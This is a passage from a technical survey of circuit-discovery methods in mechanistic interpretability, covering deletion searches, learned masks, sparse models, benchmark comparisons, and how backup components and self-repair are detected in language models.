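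Exhaustive deletion repeats the rounds until no single deletion passes, so its result is always irreducible. In the worst case, each round deletes only one component, and the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components. 500 preselected features would require up to about 125,000 tests, which would take about 21 minutes at 100 tests a second.

Binary search needs only about nine tests for 500 features, but its guarantee is weaker. It puts the features in a fixed order and deletes the first half. If the circuit still passes, it deletes half of the remaining features. If the circuit fails, it restores half of the features it just deleted. It continues until it has two circuits that differ by one feature, and only the larger one passes. The larger circuit needs that feature to pass, but many of its other features may do nothing.

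Deletion gives a stronger guarantee if the test is what *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. With such a test, if deleting a component makes the circuit fail at one point in the search, deleting it later from a smaller circuit will too, so one round is enough. The final circuit also has no group of components that can be removed together without making it fail. Ordinary tests aren't monotonic when a network has suppressors, as the example with a, b and c showed. Even with a monotonic test, the order of deletion can affect the final circuit's size, as it does in the max and min example.

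Finding the smallest circuit is much harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied networks made only of MLP layers, with neurons as components. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a circuit of at most u neurons can reproduce the network's output on a given input. An efficient method for every case would therefore also solve many well-known problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable, under the standard definitions of approximation.

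These results concern the worst case. Unless all those other problems can also be solved efficiently, no method is efficient on every network, but trained networks could be easier than the worst ones.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses blocking sets to find the smallest circuit, or a lower bound on its size, in some cases. A blocking set is a group of components whose joint removal makes the test fail. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. In the max and min example, {a, b} and {a, c} are blocking sets. The smallest set that contains a member of each is {a}, and {a} passes the test, so it is the smallest circuit. For larger networks, the method checks only small blocking sets, which still gives a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit. Checking every group of three takes 1,140 tests for 20 components but about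 166 million for 1,000.

All these guarantees depend on the test, and most tests use a limited sample of inputs. The same paper therefore uses neural network verification, which calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. It joins the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then proves that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance in that region. A second version proves this for a continuous range of replacement values. If the two regions meet certain conditions, a test that requires both proofs is monotonic.

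The researchers compared this with an ordinary sampled test in the same deletion search, replacing deleted components with zeros. The components were neurons for the digits and, for the rest, convolutional filters, which detect local image patterns.

| Images | Size with sampled test | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
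| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Most circuits found with the sampled test failed on some input close to those used to find them, but adding only a few components was enough to make a proof possible. The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, while the sampled search took less than half a second. The networks were small image models, and each circuit had at most a few dozen components. Current verification tools cannot handle the largest models, so researchers still have to rely on samples for feature circuits in language models.

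## Learning by gradient descent which components to keep

Instead of deciding on components one at a time, a search can adjust all the decisions together. Researchers give every component a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that mixes the component's own value a with its replacement value ã:

x = g a + (1 − g) ã

At g = 1 the component works normally, and at g = 0 the ablation is complete. The search then uses gradient descent to minimise

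L(g) + λ Σᵢ gᵢ

L is the loss on the task, and λ is the penalty for each open gate, so a higher λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, researchers round each gate to 0 or 1. The full set of gates is called a mask.

### How the gates learn

The gradient for a gate is

∂L/∂g = ∇ₓL · (a − ã)

Apart from its sign, this is the attribution patching estimate with the loss as the metric. Attribution patching calculates it once, in the intact network, while mask training recalculates it at every step as other gates close. In mask training, a component's score therefore depends on which others remain.

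Suppose features A and B carry the same information, and the loss is 1 − min(1, g_A + g_B). In the intact network, removing either one changes nothing, so a threshold on single effects drops both and the loss rises to 1. Suppose instead that we train the gates with λ = 0.1, starting from g_A = 1 and g_B = 0.8. At first only the penalty has a gradient, and it lowers both gates at the same rate. Their sum reaches 1 when the gates are at 0.6 and 0.4, and lowering them further would raise the loss by ten times as much as it reduces the penalty. Rounding then keeps A and drops B, which gives the smallest circuit that works.

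The example also shows two weaknesses. A was kept instead of B only because of the starting values. And if both gates had started at 1, both would have stopped at 0.5, and rounding would not determine which one to keep.

One way to push gates toward 0 or 1 is to write each gate as a sigmoid, g = 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), and raise β during training. With s = 0.5, the gate is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 10.

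Gao and colleagues use a hard gate instead, which is 1 if a learned number τ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The network then always runs as a genuine circuit, but a step function is flat on both sides of the jump, so its true gradient would never move τ. They therefore use the step in the forward pass and the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass:

∂L/∂τ ≈ (∂L/∂g) · s(1 − s)/T, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−τ/T))

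τ is restricted to values between −1 and 1. At T = 1, the factor s(1 − s)/T is 0.25 at τ = 0 and 0.20 at either limit. A closed gate therefore keeps receiving a gradient and can reopen if its component becomes useful, whereas ACDC never restores a connection it has deleted. The penalty's gradient is multiplied by the same factor, so τ tends to rise when opening the gate is expected to reduce the loss by more than λ.

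### Masks over connections and over SAE features

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues put a gate on every connection between attention heads and MLP blocks. They changed the residual stream to store each earlier output separately, instead of only the sum, so that every later component can receive its own gated selection of those outputs. They applied this method to CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion parameters.

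Uniform gradient sampling, a search method Li and Janson proposed alongside optimal ablation, also learns a mask over connections. The lower a connection's gate, the more often or more fully the method ablates it. It can learn the replacement constants in the same run, which avoids refitting them for every candidate circuit.

The 2025 interim report *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies a learned mask to SAE features. The researchers placed SAEs at only four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and let the layers in between run normally. They replaced removed features with their averages at each token position, and trained the mask so that the circuit would match the full model's logit difference. They used no error nodes, arguing that these make bad SAEs look better, because the less the features reconstruct, the more information the error nodes carry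 and the fewer features a circuit needs.

One of the resulting circuits reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features, while circuits selected by threshold in Gemma-2-2B needed about 500 nodes to recover most of the performance. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the smaller one covers only the features that carry information through four checkpoints and leaves out the complete layers between them. The circuit therefore shows what the model needs to represent at the checkpoints, but not how it computes those representations.

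A fairer comparison is with integrated gradients on the same four SAEs. For a given number of features, the mask was more faithful on every task the researchers tried, though by varying amounts. In one task, the prompt is a Python dictionary of names and ages followed by a lookup, and the model has to predict the age, or the start of an error message if the name is missing. Integrated gradients never recovered even half of the performance on this task. The two methods were much closer on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Name completion needed many features with either method, because each name requires its own feature at all four checkpoints.

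The researchers also checked whether the full model uses the features that the mask selected. They removed five random groups of 14 features from a 55-feature agreement circuit, then removed the same groups from the full model. The logit differences mostly changed by similar amounts in both. Removing the whole circuit reduced the model's performance to chance. On this necessity test, integrated gradients did as well as the mask and sometimes slightly better.

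The dictionary circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, which suggested that the model treats any repeated name as a valid key. To test this, the researchers wrote a dictionary in which the names were values instead of keys, then looked up "Ethan". The right continuation was an error message, but the model gave it a probability of only 8 per cent and gave 66 per cent to the digit 1, the first digit of an age. This is good evidence for their reading of the circuit because they ran the test on the full model, although they show only one such prompt.

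Learned masks can also do much better on necessity. For name completion in a Llama model, *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports a 69 per cent fall in accuracy after removing 35 nodes found with a mask, compared with about 6 per cent after removing about 48 nodes chosen by integrated gradients. Its training also uses interpretations of what the nodes do, so the mask may not explain the whole difference.

### Networks trained to have few connections

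Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network as well as the search for circuits. In their small transformers, each neuron connects to only a few channels of the residual stream, so a behaviour should involve fewer connections. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduce the number of weights kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains.

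The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to continue a line with "in" if it began with "for", or with a colon if it began with "while". For each task, they trained hard gates on neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

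The results depended heavily on the training settings. Gao and colleagues tuned these settings by running the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task, and early results were often poor. They also rescaled and shifted each finished circuit's logits, but say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

At any given task loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. Part of this gap may come from how edges are counted. Every nonzero weight between two retained nodes is an edge, so ten channels feeding ten neurons can make 100 edges in a dense model but only a handful in a sparse one.

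The circuits still reached the target loss when every other node was fixed at its mean over the pretraining data, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance. Learning the masks also produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient attributions, at every target loss.

### Two circuits read by hand

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to describe completely:

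1. The first MLP layer turns the embedding of the opening quotation mark into two signals. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
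3. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

To check that the query is constant, the researchers fixed it at one value across all the pretraining text. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero.

For nested lists, the model must predict either "]" or "]]". An attention head in this circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and this average represents the nesting depth. A later head applies a threshold, promoting "]]" if the average is high enough.

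An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The unpruned model did so, and its errors tracked the decline in the depth signal. It also closed a flat list with "]]" when an earlier comment contained unmatched open brackets. The misleading comment is the more specific test, because many models might do worse on longer lists for other reasons. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

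These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability. The team has done what they call preliminary work on interpreting existing models, training a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

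### Whether a pruned circuit matches the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. He measured circuit size in nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of his three tasks, and less consistently on the third. He also found four ways the pruned circuits differed from the models they came from.

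- He invented a task in which the word after a clause about a man should be "is", and after a clause about a woman, "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten.
- In the full model, an attention head looked back at the name to choose the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the head attended to every token equally, and the circuit worked because its remaining value channels responded almost only to names.
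- Some nodes changed their meaning. One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.
- Circuits often failed on new kinds of sentence. In "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could match the first name or do the opposite of the second. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability.

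The invented task is the most striking result, but it is also the easiest to guard against. The full model doesn't behave that way, so comparing its outputs with the circuit's would reveal the problem. Comparing outputs on the sentences used for pruning would not reveal the circuits that used the wrong name, because they answered those sentences correctly.

Drori attributes part of the problem to the final normalisation step, which magnifies the few contributions left after pruning. When he fixed that step's divisors at their values from the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in his larger model but worse in his smaller one.

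Drori's results may overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues' circuits, because he replaced removed nodes with zeros to get smaller circuits. He later wrote that replacing them with their means might have been more faithful, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. Gao and colleagues' predictions about lists also concern the unpruned model, so they are better evidence than a low loss after pruning. A commenter on Drori's post suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit during training. If the search always removes all of them, it can select a set whose side effects happen to cancel out.

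### Regression instead of ablation

Masks over connections become unwieldy with SAE features. Two layers with 32,768 features each have about 1.1 billion possible connections, and each would need its own gate. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the ablations with a regression called CircuitLasso. They run the model once on each prompt, record the feature strengths, and predict later features from earlier ones:

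minimise ‖Z_later − Aᵀ Z_earlier‖² + λ Σ |A_ij|

Each column of Z holds the feature strengths for one prompt, averaged over its tokens. The penalty sets most entries of A to zero, and the rest are the proposed edges. A has as many entries as a mask would have gates, but fitting A splits into a separate regression for each later feature and needs no backward passes through the model. Every local minimum is also a global minimum.

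Yin and colleagues tested the method on activations of ordinary components in 16 small transformers with known circuits, plus one name-completion model. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, counting both missed and invented edges, and EAP-IG averaged 2.98. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per case and EAP-IG took 49. Neither method was accurate. The 16 known circuits have only 3.3 edges on average, so returning an empty graph would give 3.3 errors on them, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso and 2.2 for EAP-IG.

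For SAE features in GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues used sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Ablating the features selected by the regression gave faithfulness and complement scores similar to those of a version of Marks and colleagues' method without error nodes. The edges are less certain, because a regression detects features that occur together whether or not one causes the other. One edge ran from a hunger feature to a feature for words such as "himself", probably because the dataset contains sentences like "He said that himself was hungry". Yin and colleagues ablated edges only in their linear approximation, not in the model.

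Yin and colleagues also repeated the professor-and-nurse test. On Gemma-2-9B, finding the features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and accuracy after retraining was 96.9 per cent, compared with 96.0 for SHIFT. This version of the test used features from a single layer, so it supports the choice of features but doesn't test edges between them. They leave a comparison with learned masks to future work.

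### The methods on a shared benchmark

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues compares methods on the same models, tasks and input pairs. The table gives the distance between circuit and model (CMD), where 0 is the best score, for cases where the learned mask has a result. The last three rows come from a 2025 competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The methods in every row except the second choose connections between heads and MLP blocks.

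| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Attribution of whole nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
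| Average of that mask and three EAP variants | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG scores, filtered and optimised | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average in the original comparison, and the mask was close behind on name completion. EAP-IG needs only a few passes through the network, while the mask used so much memory that it could be run only on the two smallest models. Choosing connections by their exact effects sometimes gave poor circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples because the method is slow, and the effects of individual connections may not predict what happens when many are removed at once.

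The scores depend little on small circuits, however. CMD averages over circuits that keep from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections. Circuits that keep more than 50 per cent contribute half of the total, and those that keep less than 1 per cent contribute about a hundredth. Even if a mask found far better small circuits than EAP-IG, as masks did for Gemma's features and Gao and colleagues' neurons, its score would barely improve.

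The benchmark also doesn't show how greedy search compares, because its published results don't include ACDC. Some entries build circuits greedily, but from fixed scores, without retesting anything. The method in the last row replaces the greedy step with integer programming, which optimises the whole selection at once. It also discards connections whose scores change sign between samples of the data. Its circuits were among the best on most tasks, but they did worse than EAP-IG's on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.14.

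*IBCircuit* (2026) compares a learned method with ACDC on GPT-2 small circuits that researchers had traced by hand. The learned method recovered more of the name-completion circuit, while ACDC recovered more of the Greater-Than circuit. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* reported a search over heads and MLPs that accounts for interactions. Its average CMD across 12 combinations of model and task was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr, a competing method whose circuits tended to outperform the full model.

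None of these rankings covers circuits of SAE features. A separate part of the benchmark used learned masks to find the features that hold a given piece of information, such as the answer to a science question. Researchers swapped the selected features between two runs and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For the answer token in Gemma-2-2B, it did so 70 per cent of the time with SAE features, averaged over layers, and 82 per cent of the time with ordinary coordinates of the residual stream.

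## Completing a circuit: missing suppliers and backup components

Selecting a circuit's components by score can leave out parts that the model needs, for two main reasons. First, a selected component may depend on upstream components, its suppliers, that scored too low to be selected. When researchers test the circuit by ablating everything outside it, the selected component loses most of its input and contributes little, so the circuit fails to reproduce the behaviour. Second, the model may have a backup component that does almost nothing until another component is removed. If the circuit leaves out the backup, the behaviour can survive when researchers ablate the circuit.

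### Finding what drives a selected component

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example with SAE features. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered sequences. It included a general succession feature, which promotes the next item in a list. No edges led into this feature, so the circuit did not show how the model builds the feature from the text.

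Mueller ran the same search, but used the feature's own activation as the metric instead of the next token. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers, which fed features for sequences of numbers and then features for increasing sequences. In another path, features for commas fed features for commas inside lists of numbers. The search also returned features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data. Repeating the search for every feature in a circuit would therefore add many irrelevant features, and Mueller recommends using more varied data to filter them out.

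In September 2026, Oskin automated the search for suppliers, using neurons and attention channels instead of SAE features. He explains one prediction at a time. A set of components passes if the model still predicts the same token after he zeroes all neurons and attention channels outside the set at that position.

He measures how much an upstream component v supplies to a neuron u by

supply(v → u) = a_v (w_v · r_u)

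Here a_v is the activation of v, w_v is the vector v adds to the residual stream, and r_u is the vector of u's input weights. The formula omits a rescaling step that is the same for all of u's suppliers. These scores identify real causes of a neuron's activation. When Oskin removed a neuron's eight largest suppliers, the neuron's activation fell to 0.34 of its normal value, whereas removing eight random upstream components left it unchanged.

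### Seed, repair and cut

The search has three steps:

1. **Seed.** Rank all components by their signed contribution to the predicted token's logit. Take the shortest list from the top of this ranking whose removal changes the prediction.
2. **Repair.** If the model does not predict the token with only this set, find the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below its normal value. Add its suppliers, largest first, until it recovers. Repeat until the token returns.
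3. **Cut.** Measure how well the set does without each member. Delete the largest group of the least useful members that the set can spare, and repeat until every remaining member is needed.

Suppose the seed contains a neuron that normally adds 2.0 to the token's logit but adds only 0.4 when the rest of the position is zeroed, a shortfall of 1.6. If no other member has a larger shortfall, the search restores this neuron's main supplier, checks whether the neuron has recovered, and adds the next supplier if it hasn't. The predicted token also counts as a member during this step, so the search can add components that contribute to it directly.

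In Oskin's GPT-2-style model of 46,080 components, the median seed had 13 components. Removing the same number of random components rarely changed the prediction. A seed's components are necessary as a group, but some may not matter individually, because the search goes down the ranking without testing each one.

The search found a set for 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of eight components. About half of the other 35 needed no components because the token's embedding alone produced the prediction, and the search failed on the rest. For comparison, Oskin kept only eight random components on each of the 115 predictions, and these never produced the right token. The eight components with the highest contributions produced it on only 7 per cent.

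The poor result for the top-ranked components suggests that suppliers matter a great deal. Ranking by direct contribution favours late layers, and late components depend on input from earlier ones. In one example, the model continues "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". Removing one attention channel in the second layer changes this prediction, although "have" is not among the thousand tokens that the channel promotes most. The channel feeds a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which feeds a neuron in the last layer that promotes "have" more than any other token.

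Two checks suggest that the search does not succeed by accident. Failed searches had collected 489 components on average, so adding more components is not enough. Oskin also kept the finished sets in other contexts, where the intact model predicts a different token. Only 7 per cent still produced the original token, so most sets respond to the context instead of always promoting the same token.

The model often has several small sets of components that can each produce the token. When Oskin repeated the search from random starting sets, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size. He compared each pair of results by their Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.31, far above the 0.0004 expected for random sets, but a fifth of the pairs shared no components.

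The results have important limits:

- The test covers one position. Every other position runs normally, so an attention channel in the set can bring in information that thousands of other components helped compute.
- Every step checks whether the known answer has returned. The search therefore proves that a small sufficient set exists, but could not have predicted the answer.
- The sizes are upper bounds, because a smaller set may exist that the search did not find.
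- For a typical neuron in a set, only about a tenth of its normal input comes from other members. The set therefore reproduces the token without reproducing most of the original computation.

The search also gets harder in deeper models. A few dozen runs are usually enough for a 12-layer model, but in a 24-layer model some predictions remained unsolved after ten times as many.

A simpler approach is to add every major supplier, then their suppliers, and so on. Oskin tried this, adding enough suppliers at each step to cover 90 per cent of a neuron's input. The set grew from 53 components to 736, or 1.6 per cent of the model. Across 150 predictions, these larger sets preserved 60 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for equally large sets from the top of the ranking. In a first sample of 28 predictions, the supplier sets had seemed much better, preserving 54 per cent compared with 32. Tracing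 all the suppliers helps explain where a component's input comes from, but does not reliably produce a sufficient circuit.

### When other components take over

Self-repair is a network's tendency to recover part of the performance that an ablation should have removed. The best-known example is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads that can do the same.

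*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these backups work. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs during the removal lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused part of the recovery.

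Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing only the name movers would wrongly suggest that they hardly matter, and testing each backup in the intact model would be equally misleading.

Mueller distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, two components act at the same time and either would be enough alone, like two rocks that hit a bottle together. In preemption, one component acts and stops the other from having an effect, like a rock that breaks the bottle just before a second rock arrives. The name movers and their backups are closer to preemption. In 2024, Mueller knew of no clear case of overdetermination in a large language model, because components that act together usually add to each other's effects. Oskin's separate sufficient sets might be such a case, but he showed only that each is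 enough when almost everything else at the position is zero.

Self-repair can also happen when the heads that normally suppress copying become weaker, which helps the right answer even if no other component replaces the removed one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. The backups contributed more with each removal, but the copy-suppressing heads also weakened, until their suppression had almost disappeared.

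Neurons can also contribute to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a few neurons often accounted for most of the repair in an MLP layer. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out, so listing only the strongest neurons leaves out some of the layer's response.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

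Suppose a primary component q and a backup b determine the metric m as follows:

m = q + (1 − q) b

Both q and b have the value 1 in the intact model, so m is 1. Removing b leaves m at 1, because the factor (1 − q) is 0. The gradient with respect to b is also 1 − q, which is 0. An irrelevant component n, which also has the value 1 but does not appear in the formula, has the same activation, gradient and removal effect as b. Any score based only on these three quantities is therefore the same for b and n.

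Removing q reduces the formula to m = b. Removing b as well then lowers m from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect, so we can identify the backup, b, only after removing the primary, q.

Gong and colleagues built a search on this principle in July 2026, called conditional co-ablation. The user supplies the set S of primary components. For every other component u, the method measures how the logits z change when u is removed, both with S present and with S removed:

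before = z − z without u

after = z without S − z without S and u

score(u) = E(after) − E(before)

The function E turns a list of logit changes v into a single size:

E(v) = average over inputs of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Changes to the logits of likely tokens therefore count most, and a change that shifts every logit by the same amount counts as zero.

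The subtraction is important because some components have large effects whether or not S is removed. Suppose removing S raises a backup's effect from 0.02 to 0.50 and another head's from 0.60 to 0.62. Ranking by the effects after removal would put the other head first. Conditional co-ablation ranks the backup first because it scores the backup 0.48 and the other head 0.02.

Removing all of S at once can also reveal backups that testing pairs would miss. If either of two primary components can keep a backup inactive, removing one of them together with the backup has no effect, because the backup matters only when both primaries are removed.

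### How well conditional co-ablation works

Gong and colleagues gave the method the three name movers and tested whether it ranked the eight known backups above GPT-2 small's other 133 heads. They measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

| Method | Score for finding backups |
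|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| Removal of single heads, intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Real backups are not completely inactive, which helps explain why scores from the intact model do better than chance. The proof also doesn't strictly apply to EAP-IG, which measures gradients on blended inputs where the primary component may be only partly active. EAP-IG still did worst in practice.

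Despite the high score, the list ranked some other components above backups. Average precision, which is stricter when the components sought are rare, was 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for AtP*. The test also somewhat favours methods that remove the name movers, because researchers first identified the backups by how they responded to that removal.

To check whether similar damage would produce the same ranking, the researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using these sets as S gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore finds heads that respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

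They next added the eight top-scoring heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. Their incompleteness score compares how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are removed:

D(C) = | [m(M) − m(M∖S)] − [m(C) − m(C∖S)] |

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| Circuit traced by hand, including the known backups | 0.30 |
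| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the top eight by effect after removal | 0.18 |

Conditional co-ablation halved the gap, and the simpler ranking by effect after removal reduced it further. But the heads chosen by the simpler ranking matched the real backups poorly. The researchers removed each set of heads along with the name movers and compared the output probabilities with those from removing the known backups. The set from conditional co-ablation came much closer. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one removal without containing the right components. The score is also based on only one of the many subsets that the full completeness criterion covers.

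Results beyond this circuit are positive but weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the performance lost when they prevented each head from responding to an ablation. The two rankings agreed to some extent in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by conditional co-ablation completed circuits for repeated text better than random heads did. The chosen heads beat the next most active heads of the same type in only five of those models. Much of their advantage over random heads may therefore come from choosing the right type of head.

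### Separating AND, OR and additive relations

Conditional co-ablation requires researchers to know which primary components to remove. Another approach uses both directions of patching, noising and denoising. Noising misses components in an OR relation, and denoising misses components in an AND relation. Both detect components whose effects add.

Chen and colleagues used this in 2025 to sort the connections between heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. They ran the same search in both directions and compared the results:

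- Connections found only by noising belong to AND relations.
- Connections found only by denoising belong to OR relations.
- Connections found by both have additive effects.

The removal tests mentioned earlier support the AND and OR labels. For connections labelled additive, removing two that feed the same component did clearly more damage than removing one.

The labels also fit what researchers already knew about the name-completion circuit. AND connections usually came from heads with different roles, whose contributions the next head needs to combine. OR connections almost always came from heads with the same role, as we would expect if some can substitute for others.

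Chen and colleagues add the noising and denoising effects to find all three kinds in one search. They tried this with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. For a given number of connections, removing these circuits did more damage than removing those found by noising alone, as we would expect if they include more of the OR connections. Faithfulness stayed about the same. They acknowledge that, without a gain in faithfulness, the benefit is mostly theoretical for now.

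The sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps more than denoising, some additive connections appear only in the noising result and are mistaken for AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number from both searches. But then the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising, so the method reports as many AND connections as OR connections, whatever the true numbers are.

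When a search deletes connections one at a time, noising keeps one member of an OR pair. Denoising finds both members, so the one that noising kept appears in both results and wrongly looks additive.

Denoising also misses some backups. It finds b in the formula m = q + (1 − q) b because b is 1 in the clean run, and restoring that value on the patch input raises the metric. But if b is inactive in the clean run and activates only when q is removed, its clean value is 0, and copying that value into another run does not raise the metric. Conditional co-ablation can find both kinds of backup because it removes q and then lets the network recompute b.

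### Backups among SAE features

There is much less evidence for backups among SAE features than among attention heads. Marks and colleagues eliminated subject-verb agreement behaviour in Pythia-70M by removing only a few features, which suggests that some behaviours lack effective backups.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested how features interact when removed together from Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in cells instead of text. Kendiukhov chose groups of three SAE features, mostly from the same biological pathway, and measured how removing them changed later features. Removing two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 measurements.

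Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy. It is good evidence that the features have overlapping effects, but backups would make the joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects, as happened with the name movers and their backups. A ratio below 1 can also come from an AND relation, where removing the first feature already has the full effect. The result is therefore no evidence of backups among these features, and it doesn't rule out AND relations in the model.

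Some redundancy among neurons may disappear when researchers study features instead. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP units compute explicit logical operations. Removing the output of a single unit that distinguished function words from content words had almost no effect, because many other units carried the same information. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. An SAE feature for that direction would combine these copies into one component, but it would not include copies in other layers.

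One could look for backup features directly with conditional co-ablation. Scoring all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B took Gong and colleagues 35 seconds. At the same speed, scoring 10,700 candidate features would take about half an hour. Gradients could make this much faster. When the researchers compared AtP* scores with and without the name movers, they recovered the backup heads almost as well, with a score of 0.938.

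Researchers have to choose candidate backup features from the run after the ablation, because a backup feature may be inactive until the primary features are gone. But a feature that switches on after the ablation isn't necessarily a backup. In a TopK SAE, for example, it may switch on only because another feature has dropped out of the top k. Holding the new features at zero and measuring the output would show whether they contribute to the recovery.

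### Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

A component that does nothing on the current input cannot help explain the current output, but many apparent backups may already contribute to the output of the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this in four models of about seven to nine billion parameters, which judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

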